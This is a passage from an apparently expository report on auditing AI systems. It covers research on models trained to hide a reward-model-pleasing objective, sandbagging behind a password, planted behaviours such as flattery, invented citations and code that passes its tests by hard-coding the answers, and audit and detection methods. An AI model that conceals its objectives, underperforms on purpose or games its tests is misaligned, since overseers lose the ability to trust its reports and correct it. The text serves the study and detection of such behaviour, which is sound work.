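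An omission like this shows that the account is incomplete, but it does not prove deceit. For that, the model would have to have somehow registered the influence and left it out in order to mislead. The sentence about religion may have shifted the probabilities of later words without becoming a step in the reasoning. The model may also have learned from human writing which reasons people usually give for refusing a loan, and reproduced those.

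Even a model that mentions a hint in its reasoning but not in its answer may just have learned to keep its answers short. Showing deceit would require other evidence, such as reasoning in which the model plans the omission or an examination of its activations. Arcuschin and colleagues leave the question of intent open, but note that anyone who relies on the reasoning to monitor a model will miss the hint's influence whether or not the model meant to hide it.

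Hint tests may also become less useful, because fewer hints change the answers of stronger models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning is faithful. Developers also report that the written reasoning of some newer models is becoming less dependable as evidence.

### From explanation to test

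An auditor can test a model's self-explanation by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the bank's agent answers that it would have approved the loan at an income of €2,700 instead of €2,400. The auditor submits each version 20 times, always in a new conversation. If the agent approves the original once and the changed version 18 times, the suggested change works.

The suggested increase may still be much larger than necessary, so the auditor next tries €2,550 and keeps halving the interval that contains the cut-off. Five rounds narrow the €300 interval to less than €10, as long as it contains only one cut-off. An overly large suggestion is therefore a useful starting point. If €2,700 fails, the explanation was wrong, and the auditor has to look at higher incomes or other inputs.

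If the agent instead gives a rule, such as that rent and repayments must not exceed half the applicant's income, the auditor can write down what the rule predicts for a range of other applications before submitting them. The most informative tests are applications close to the limit and pairs of applications that differ only in something the rule doesn't mention.

Even if a model's explanation never mentions sex or religion, that is no reason to skip the tests for them. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for unmentioned factors, using only black-box access and the models' written reasoning. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, varying that factor, and the program tests whether significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other. The program discards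 any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the changed decisions, because it no longer counts as unmentioned.

This search found effects that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. But it can only find factors that the first model proposes. It would also miss a factor that changes equal numbers of decisions in each direction, as the names Thomas and Julia did.

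## A language model with a hidden objective: what each level of access revealed

An auditor can check a model's stated reason by changing the input, but has to know which input to change. That is much harder if training has taught the model to hide what drives its answers. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the results of a game in which four teams of researchers tried to find such a model's objective. The model was a version of Claude, the company's language model, that they had trained to pursue the objective without disclosing it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams got the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send queries through an API. The first three teams found the objective, and the fourth didn't, despite extensive efforts. Marks said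 such audits took a few days.

### Training a model to hide its objective

Developers often train a chat model using a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model is biased towards recipes that contain chocolate, for example, the chat model can learn to add chocolate whether or not anyone wants it.

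Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases of this kind and trained Claude to exploit them, so that its objective was to please reward models rather than users. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in three stages:

- They trained the model on invented documents that described the 52 biases.
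- They had it write several answers to each prompt, and trained it to prefer the answers that exploited the most biases to those that exploited the fewest.
- They had Claude try to get the objective out of it in many different conversations, and trained it to prefer the replies that revealed nothing.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage of training, and the model learned to exploit those as well. This suggests it had learned a general objective instead of a list of separate habits. Concealment was also part of the objective, because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge such biases.

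In one test conversation, an answer about photosynthesis gave a figure of 3.5%, restated it as odds of 1 to 28 and ended by recommending documentaries. When the user asked about these habits, the version of the model from before the third stage attributed them to biases in reward models. The finished version replied that odds were a flexible way to express probabilities and that it thought the recommendations were valuable. An auditor who relied on the finished version's explanation would not have learned of any connection to reward models.

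### Questions, documents and features

The simplest way to investigate such a model is to talk to it. An auditor who asks for enough recipes will notice the chocolate in them, and may notice quirks in other answers. But each quirk could have its own cause, and the model gives harmless answers when asked directly about the cause.

The concealment training covered only what the model wrote as the assistant. A language model can continue any text, so an auditor can also have it write the user's next message. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original experiment, 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. When the researchers instead had the model complete a third-person text about the assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the completions did. At these rates, an auditor would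 need about 250 user messages to have a 95% chance of getting at least one that revealed something, but only about 25 third-person texts.

These methods don't need access to the weights, but they need an interface that lets the auditor choose whose turn the model writes, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. They also depend on gaps in the concealment training. In the replication, both methods worked before the third stage but almost never worked after it.

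Auditors with the training data can search it by meaning. A semantic search converts each document and the auditor's question into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. An auditor who has noticed the chocolate could search for it, find a document that describes reward models' bias toward chocolate, and discover the other biases from there.

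With the weights, the auditor can also examine activations. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number in it rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rewrite each activation *v* as a sum of a few parts:

*v* ≈ *f*₁·*d*₁ + *f*₂·*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ·*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is at this point in the text. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

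| *v* − the sum |² + *λ* · ( *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ ),  with no *f* below zero

The first term penalises an inaccurate sum, and the second penalises using many features at once, so most of the *f* end up at zero. The features come without names, so a researcher reads the passages in which a feature is most active and infers what it represents. If those passages mention cocoa, pralines and brownies, the feature probably represents chocolate.

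In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. They ranked its features by how active they were at the marker that introduces the assistant's answer, and examined the top 20. One, number 30277, was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimals, recommending films or urging people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents that described the biases. This is good evidence that the quirks had a common source, which an auditor couldn't have established from the answers alone.

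An auditor could easily have missed the feature, though, after seeing that in the original Llama it was active mostly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game with their model and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

### What four teams can show

The result fits the view that auditors need deep access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the API team. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did, because the three successful teams had both.

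Their data was unusually helpful because the documents used to plant the objective also described it. If an objective arose by accident from a reward model's real biases, there would be no such documents. The autoencoder in the original audit also had an advantage, because its training data included the invented documents.

The teams also examined only one model, and it had a hidden objective. The game therefore couldn't show how often the same methods would lead a team to report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

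### Automated investigators

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that investigated the same model with chat, data search and a sparse autoencoder. Working alone, the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

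Some of that gain comes from trying more often. If each independent attempt has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 43% of the time. Anthropic pooled many runs, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the correct answer was sometimes overlooked among the wrong ones.

Semantic search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. But the researchers developed the agent using this same game, so its success rate may be higher than on an unfamiliar model.

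*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool set-ups, for a total of 11,648 audits.

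| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages that the target writes, prompted in bulk by a helper model | 53.2% |
| First words of the target's answer, chosen in bulk by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that holds many probing conversations | 30.9% |
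| Activations altered to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful methods used queries. Tools that read or altered activations helped only with some models. The sparse autoencoder helped little on average, but on one model trained to criticise laws on AI, it raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the bulk query methods found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

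How the researchers had trained the behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. They trained half of the models on documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it, then trained all of them to conceal it. The weaker form of concealment training used only replies that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stronger form also used revealing replies as examples to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues found that before concealment training, the models trained on documents revealed the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. After the stronger form, the figures were about 2% and 1%.

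Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits of models taught with documents and given the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% for models taught with conversations and given the stronger training. On those hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Text continuation reached a success rate of over 80% on models taught with documents, probably because a model trained on documents about its behaviour tends to write more of them, which in effect let the investigator recover training data through queries.

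One planted behaviour shows why auditors need leads about what to test. The model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated everybody else normally. An auditor could expose this with a paired test that changed only the user's employer, but would first have to think of Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When the investigator had the model write user messages in bulk, many of the simulated users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried different employers and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training.

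Useful evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right answer. Another model wrote programs that passed their tests by containing the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. This gap limits what *AuditBench* can show about access, because a more capable investigator might have made better use of the same features. The investigator also had no tool for searching the training data, one of the two kinds of tool that had mattered most in Anthropic's earlier game.

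### A game that included harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors would also accuse harmless models. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, trained two models to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three harmless models, some with distracting quirks such as double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models. One query with the password would have exposed them, but the auditors couldn't guess it.

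In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes did better than the prompts, but the distracting quirks caused false positives.

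In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. The method would work well for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. Because there was only one team of auditors, the researchers can't estimate how often each technique works. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for other reasons.

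### Changing an activation instead of an input

Access to activations lets an auditor ask what the model would have answered if its internal state had been different. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with steering. They recorded activations while the model processed honest and dishonest answers, and took the difference as a direction *u*. While the model answered a new question, they replaced each activation *v* in one layer with

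*v′* = *v* + *α*·*u*

where *α* sets the size of the change. The investigator saw the normal answer and the altered one side by side. Karvonen and Marks had used a related method on hiring models to cancel a direction that represented race.

The investigator did worse with the altered answers than with chat alone, largely because the altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour.

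One possible reason is that the altered state may not match anything a real input would produce. Suppose two numbers inside a model represent how formal and how long a message is, and in real messages they always rise together, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An auditor who adds 3 to the first number turns (1, 1) into (4, 1), which no message produces. The later layers still compute an answer from it, but they weren't trained on such values. The result is true of the network but doesn't show what it would do in use. The Rotterdam reporters had a similar problem with parents who had no children, but they could list the links between inputs and exclude such people, whereas nobody has such a list for activations.

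An auditor can guard against this by making the same change to a model known not to have the behaviour. If that model also admits to it, the first model's admission is not evidence of the behaviour. The auditor can also treat the altered answer as a lead and look for an ordinary prompt that brings out the same behaviour.

Impossible states are less of a problem when the auditor wants to rule something out. Casper and colleagues describe attacks on a model's activations, which search for internal changes that make it fail. If the range of changes covers every state that real inputs can produce, along with some impossible ones, and nothing in that range makes the model fail, then no real input will either. In practice the search can't try every state, so finding no failure isn't proof, but it is stronger evidence than finding none with prompts. Most of the evidence Casper and colleagues cite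 in support of these attacks comes from image models.

### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries can't do a rigorous audit. The auditor can't try every input or study the model separately from any filters the operator has put around it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

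They give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With queries, an auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from them whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier could do this, the model couldn't treat the two groups differently, even in conversations nobody has tried. (In practice, an auditor can only report that the classifiers tried so far have failed.)

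Cen and Alur argue that the same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor can't be certain what a particular model does without access to the trained model. Queries are the least intrusive form of access. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to a crash test plus an inspection of every part. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and the same test works on systems of different designs. They therefore regard query access as the minimum for any meaningful audit.

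The two papers partly agree. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful, and auditors with white-box access can send them too. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. Citing Casper and colleagues, they also agree that deeper access can reveal more about how to fix a fault. The papers differ on how often auditors need more than queries. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit that has to work at scale can't be tailored to every system.

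The hidden-objective experiments suggest that an auditor's need for more than queries depends on whether the auditor already knows what to measure. New York's law on hiring software asks for selection rates, and Cen and Alur doubt that calculating them requires more than queries. The four teams weren't told what to measure. Documents and features could suggest what to look for, but testing those suggestions still required querying the model, for example by asking for a recipe to see whether it added chocolate. *AuditBench* shows, however, that well-designed queries can also provide leads, and that activations can distract an investigator who doesn't know how to use them.

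Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, so the meaning of an unsuccessful search depends on the presumption the auditor starts from. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with the rules, it passes unless the evidence shows otherwise. Under that presumption, the API team would have passed the model despite its hidden objective, and the developer would have had no reason to give the team deeper access. If the auditor presumes that the system doesn't comply, the developer has to supply enough evidence to show that it does, and so has a reason to offer deeper access. Cen and Alur don't favour either presumption for every case, since the choice decides who bears the burden of proof.

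### Deep access without handing over the weights

Developers have good reason to keep a model's weights private, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let outsiders work with the internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

One option is a graded interface that starts with plain queries, then adds the probabilities behind each answer, then activations and gradients, and finally the ability to train the model further. OpenAI already let customers train GPT-3.5 further without seeing its weights. The developer has to build and maintain each function, and an auditor with a new method must wait until the interface supports it.

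Such an interface can also leak weights if it answers certain combinations of requests. Each weight multiplies an incoming activation, so if the interface reports that the activation is 2 and the product is 6, the weight must be 3. Enough such requests would reveal the whole model, but leaking a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

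The auditor can also write code that the developer runs. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops software for this kind of remote work. The auditor gets a mock model and mock data in the same format as the real ones and uses them to write and debug a test. The developer checks the code, runs it on the real model and returns the result. To repeat the search that found feature 30277, the code would need to return only a ranking of features and some passages in which they were active.

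This allows almost any calculation that the developer will approve, but it is slow for open-ended investigations, where auditors choose each test based on the last result. If approval takes one working day, 20 rounds take four weeks. The mock model helps auditors find errors in their code but can't show how the real model behaves. The developer also sees each test before it runs, and could refuse an awkward one or prepare the model for it.

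Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises, with full access to the model on machines they can't copy from. This is faster and more flexible than either remote method, but the auditors have to travel, and the developer has to provide space, computers and supervision. Casper and colleagues compare it with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Because auditors could still disclose what they remember, the arrangement also needs confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without a supporting law, developers could enforce such agreements on outsiders as easily as on employees. But they add that employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

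With any of these methods, auditors don't get training data, internal test results or conversations with staff unless the developer provides them. When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models were publicly known to have had only query access and limited documentation. By 2026, some evaluators worked inside the companies.

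## Hosted models that change after the audit

An AI company goes on updating its model after outside auditors leave. Customers usually reach the model through an API on servers run by the developer or a hosting company, so they can't see whether the weights are still the ones the auditors examined.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early and much-quoted comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to reason step by step. Half the numbers were prime. The March version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%, barely better than chance. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, and it called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

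Some headlines presented the study as proof that ChatGPT was getting dumber. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper's first version, objected that a model can behave differently without having lost an ability. Models acquire their abilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. Companies then regularly fine-tune them, which is much cheaper and affects which abilities they display. The paper's first version had also tested the models only on prime numbers. When the reply added 500 composite numbers, the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither could tell the two apart.

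The 84.0% comes from a later version of the paper, which includes composite numbers. The two results probably differ because the composites were chosen differently. The reply used only composites with no prime factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, and only about 5% of those are that hard.

James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said in Scientific American's article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say whether either model was improving or declining in general. An auditor doesn't need to settle that, because a finding about what a system would decide is out of date once the system decides differently, even if a new prompt could restore the old behaviour.

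OpenAI had labelled its two versions, but other changes come without a label, and some happen without the company's knowledge. In 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with altered instructions on three occasions, which its developer, xAI, blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. The same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found the bugs. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

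### Detecting a change from outside

An auditor can't detect a change by asking one question twice, because chance alone can alter the answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers instead. One comes from a reference, such as published weights or the same API at an earlier date, and the other from the API under test. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

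MMD = average similarity within the first collection + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the API returns "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the API match with probability 0.52, and one from each match with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the models were identical, it would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

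To check whether noise could explain the result, the auditor can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time (the median across models and types of change). It therefore missed nearly a quarter of such changes. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. One provider's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers,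 whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this.)

Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities behind each token, and these numbers reveal much more than the text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities of the five to twenty likeliest candidates. Repeated queries give slightly different values, so the researchers average them and compute

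*S* = average over the tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

If three tokens had means of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 last week and have means of −0.3, −1.7 and −4.2 today, *S* is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. As before, random splits show whether that is more than noise. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

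Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 hosted models over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. Almost all of the 29 were open models run by hosting companies, and the 19 models that OpenAI hosted showed no suspected changes. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

Only 23% of the models that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, presents a method that needs only the output text. The method uses prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most likely token, and a slight change to the weights rarely changes which token that is when one is clearly ahead. But a slight change easily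 breaks a tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time instead of alternating between two.

The researchers try short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every check. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, its three samples will all match by chance one time in four, but this happens for all five prompts in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks.

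| Method | What the API must return | Answers per check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | About 250 | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 an hour, compared in blocks of 24 | 29 of 189 changed in about four months |
| Tied prompts | Text | 15 | 8 of 53 changed in 23 days |

The first result measures something different from the other two, because a provider can serve a compressed model from the first day and never change it. The provider's public changelog directly confirms one of the eight changes in the last row, in which Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to another with 14 billion.

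None of these methods identifies what changed. New weights, new instructions and new graphics processors can all produce a positive result. A negative result doesn't prove that the model is unchanged either. A test of the first token can miss a change that only makes answers shorter, and a provider that recognises the monitoring queries could treat them differently from other users' queries.

### How much a clean result covers

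After an alarm, the auditor has to find out whether the change affects decisions, which takes far more queries than detecting it. Suppose the auditor sends the bank's loan agent *n* randomly chosen applications that it ought to accept, and it accepts them all. The agent may still wrongly refuse a share *p* of such applications. The chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the largest *p* that leaves this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound:

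(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 3,000 clean trials the bound is one in 1,000, so a bank with 200,000 such applications a year could still wrongly refuse up to 200 of them.

Comparing two versions is harder when both sometimes refuse. If the old version refused 10% of applications and the new one refuses 12%, the number of queries the auditor needs for each version is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

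The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 queries per version, and detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take almost 15,000.

Sending the same applications to both versions can greatly reduce the number of applications needed. If 3% of applications switch from acceptance to refusal and 1% switch the other way, about 780 are enough. But the auditor must have saved the original applications and answers, because the old version may no longer be available.

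These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet. An auditor who writes ten applications and sends each under 300 names gets 3,000 answers but learns about little more than ten applications. The system could fail on every input of a kind missing from the sample, and the bound would not change. The sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's game would have given the same poor answers to any number of test questions that didn't contain the password.

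An overall average can also hide a change that affects only a rare group. Suppose 1% of applicants are self-employed, and an update makes the agent refuse all of them instead of 10%. The overall refusal rate rises from 10% to 10.9%, which takes about 18,000 queries per version to detect. An auditor who thought to test self-employed applicants separately would probably notice the change after ten queries.

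The Llama tests had the same problem with coverage. One provider's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on prompts to continue Wikipedia articles but failed on programming tasks and general instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to companies that resell access to models such as GPT-5. It cautions that a pass covers only the evaluated samples and doesn't certify that the reseller serves the real model.

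### Advice that an update makes void

Updates can also break promises that an operator has made to individuals. The bank told the woman with the €40,000 income that it would have lent her the money if she had missed no payments. A year later her record is clean and she has spent a fifth year at her address, so the old scorecard would give her 2.1, enough for the loan. But the bank has updated the scorecard, and each thousand euros of income now adds 0.035 to the score instead of 0.04. She scores 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9, and the bank refuses her again.

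The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies right on the boundary between refusal and approval, and almost any update moves the boundary. A "robust" counterfactual keeps some distance from it. Formally, it is the nearest application *x′* for which

probability that *M′* approves *x′* ≥ *p*

where *M′* is a model drawn from a stated set of possible future models. If the bank had also told the woman to earn another €7,500, the advice would have survived this update. It would also have asked more of her, a distance of 2.75 instead of 2.0 on the scale that counts €10,000 or one missed payment as one unit.

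The guarantee holds only for the future models it assumes. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that researchers typically assume the model keeps its architecture and only its parameters change, usually through retraining on slightly different data. Some methods assume that every parameter stays within a small distance of its old value.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust explanation methods against eight kinds of model change on four datasets. Small random changes to the parameters altered under 1% of the models' predictions, while retraining on a resampled version of the data altered 4.9%. On breast tumour data, 94% of one method's explanations survived the small changes it was designed for, but only 11% survived retraining the same network from a different random starting point. The method's guarantee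 didn't cover retraining, so this result doesn't contradict it.

Other methods did much better. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) introduced BetaRCE, which lets the user define a set of possible models and estimates the probability that an explanation stays valid across it. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, over 91% of its explanations stayed valid under each kind of change on each dataset. Another method, RobX, never fell below 99.4%, but it required the largest changes from people. On a home-loan dataset, its stricter setting required 43% more change than its milder one, with no gain in robustness.

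Robust advice can also be unfair. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) that future models are most likely to agree about applications that resemble many past successes, and most past successes come from the majority. Robust advice therefore pushes everyone to qualify the way the majority does, which widens existing gaps between groups. An applicant whose finances are sound but unusual loses the options that would have suited her.

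They propose that operators carry part of the burden. Retraining can produce many models that are about equally accurate but give different decisions for individuals. If three candidate models would approve 70%, 80% and 90% of applications altered to follow the bank's past advice, the bank can choose the third with little or no loss of accuracy. An auditor can check this by keeping past explanations, submitting the altered applications to the new model and counting how many it approves. The contractual promise that Wachter and colleagues suggest would protect the applicant even when no candidate model would approve her after she followed the advice.

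### Proving which model answered

With all these tests, an auditor infers from a model's answers whether it has changed. Cryptography lets an operator prove that an answer came from a particular model without showing anyone the weights. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri) suggested that a trusted third party hold the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses two tools that remove the need for that third party.

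The first is a commitment, a short string computed from the weights and published in advance. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the operator can't later produce different weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a calculation on secret numbers was correct without learning anything else about them.

*ExpProof* applies these tools to LIME, a popular method of explanation. LIME invents applications close to the real one, records how the model decides them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The inputs with the largest weights in that formula are the explanation. For a bank, the protocol would run as follows:

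1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture and the settings for LIME can be public.
2. The applicant sends her application and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate 300 applications near hers, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
4. The bank runs the model on them, computes the explanation, and produces a proof that every step used the committed weights.
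5. The applicant, or an auditor on her behalf, checks the proof against the published commitment.

Proving every step of the search for the best linear formula would take too long, so the bank proves only that its formula is very close to the best one. Checking this is much easier than finding the formula.

Yadav and colleagues tried this on census and credit data with 14 to 23 inputs. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and their random forests had five or six trees. For the networks, a proof took up to about a minute and a half to generate on a 64-processor server and about 0.12 seconds to check. A variant called BorderLIME first searches in a few random directions for a nearby application that gets the opposite decision, then explains the model's behaviour there. Generating a proof for this variant took 4.85 minutes.

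These times are practical for a small scoring model. The Austrian energy supplier in the KSV1870 case received at least 6,000 applications a month. Proofs for one version of LIME take 1.17 minutes on average, so 6,000 of them would take about 117 hours on one such server. But for a language model with 13 billion parameters, Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs several minutes per proof, which is too slow for a busy service.

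With a counterfactual explanation, the bank should have less to prove than with LIME, because it only has to show that the committed model rejects the original application and approves the altered one. Proving that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, and BorderLIME doesn't prove this because it searches in only a few directions.

The proof also doesn't establish that the committed model is fair, or that LIME describes it well. Operators can make explanations look better than the model is, and *ExpProof* guarantees only that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. Yadav and colleagues say that protecting against faults in the model itself would take a proof of how the operator trained it, which they leave to others. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers such a proof for XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, the technique behind Rotterdam's welfare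 model. It can prove that a model came from a committed set of data through a stated procedure, but an auditor would still need to see the data to judge whether it was any good.

An operator might also prove a general claim about how the model behaves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes how to prove that a hidden, committed system meets a formal specification. Tools like soid can check every case in a range for a small program, and a company could in principle prove that such a program always obeys a rule without disclosing the code. But the operator first needs an ordinary proof that the system meets the specification, and nobody has one for a large language model.

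The commitment may be the most useful part for an auditor. If the audit report includes the commitment to the audited model, anyone who later receives a proof can check whether it refers to the same model. An operator that updates the weights has to publish a new commitment, which shows everyone that the audit describes an older version.

### When to audit again

A commitment to the weights covers only the weights, but the bank's agent also depends on its instructions, its tools and the applications it receives. A change to any of these can make an audit out of date.

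A change to the weights is the clearest reason to test a model again, and the tests shouldn't be limited to what the operator says the update was for. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. An update meant to improve the bank's chatbot might likewise change how the same model judges loans. Compressing a model to save money also changes its weights.

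A new prompt can matter as much as new weights. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, adding details about the employer was enough to make a racial gap appear. If the bank adds a sentence telling its agent to be more selective, the auditor should repeat the paired tests with that sentence included. A monitor that queries the underlying model directly would not detect the change, because the sentence is in the bank's software.

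Changes to an agent's tools are harder to monitor from outside. Suppose the bank connects its agent to a second credit bureau. The weights and instructions stay the same, but the agent now finds more missed payments, requests more payslips and refuses more people. The auditor needs the operator to report new tools and data sources. It also needs fresh traces to see how the agent uses them, even if agents produce more records than anyone can read in full.

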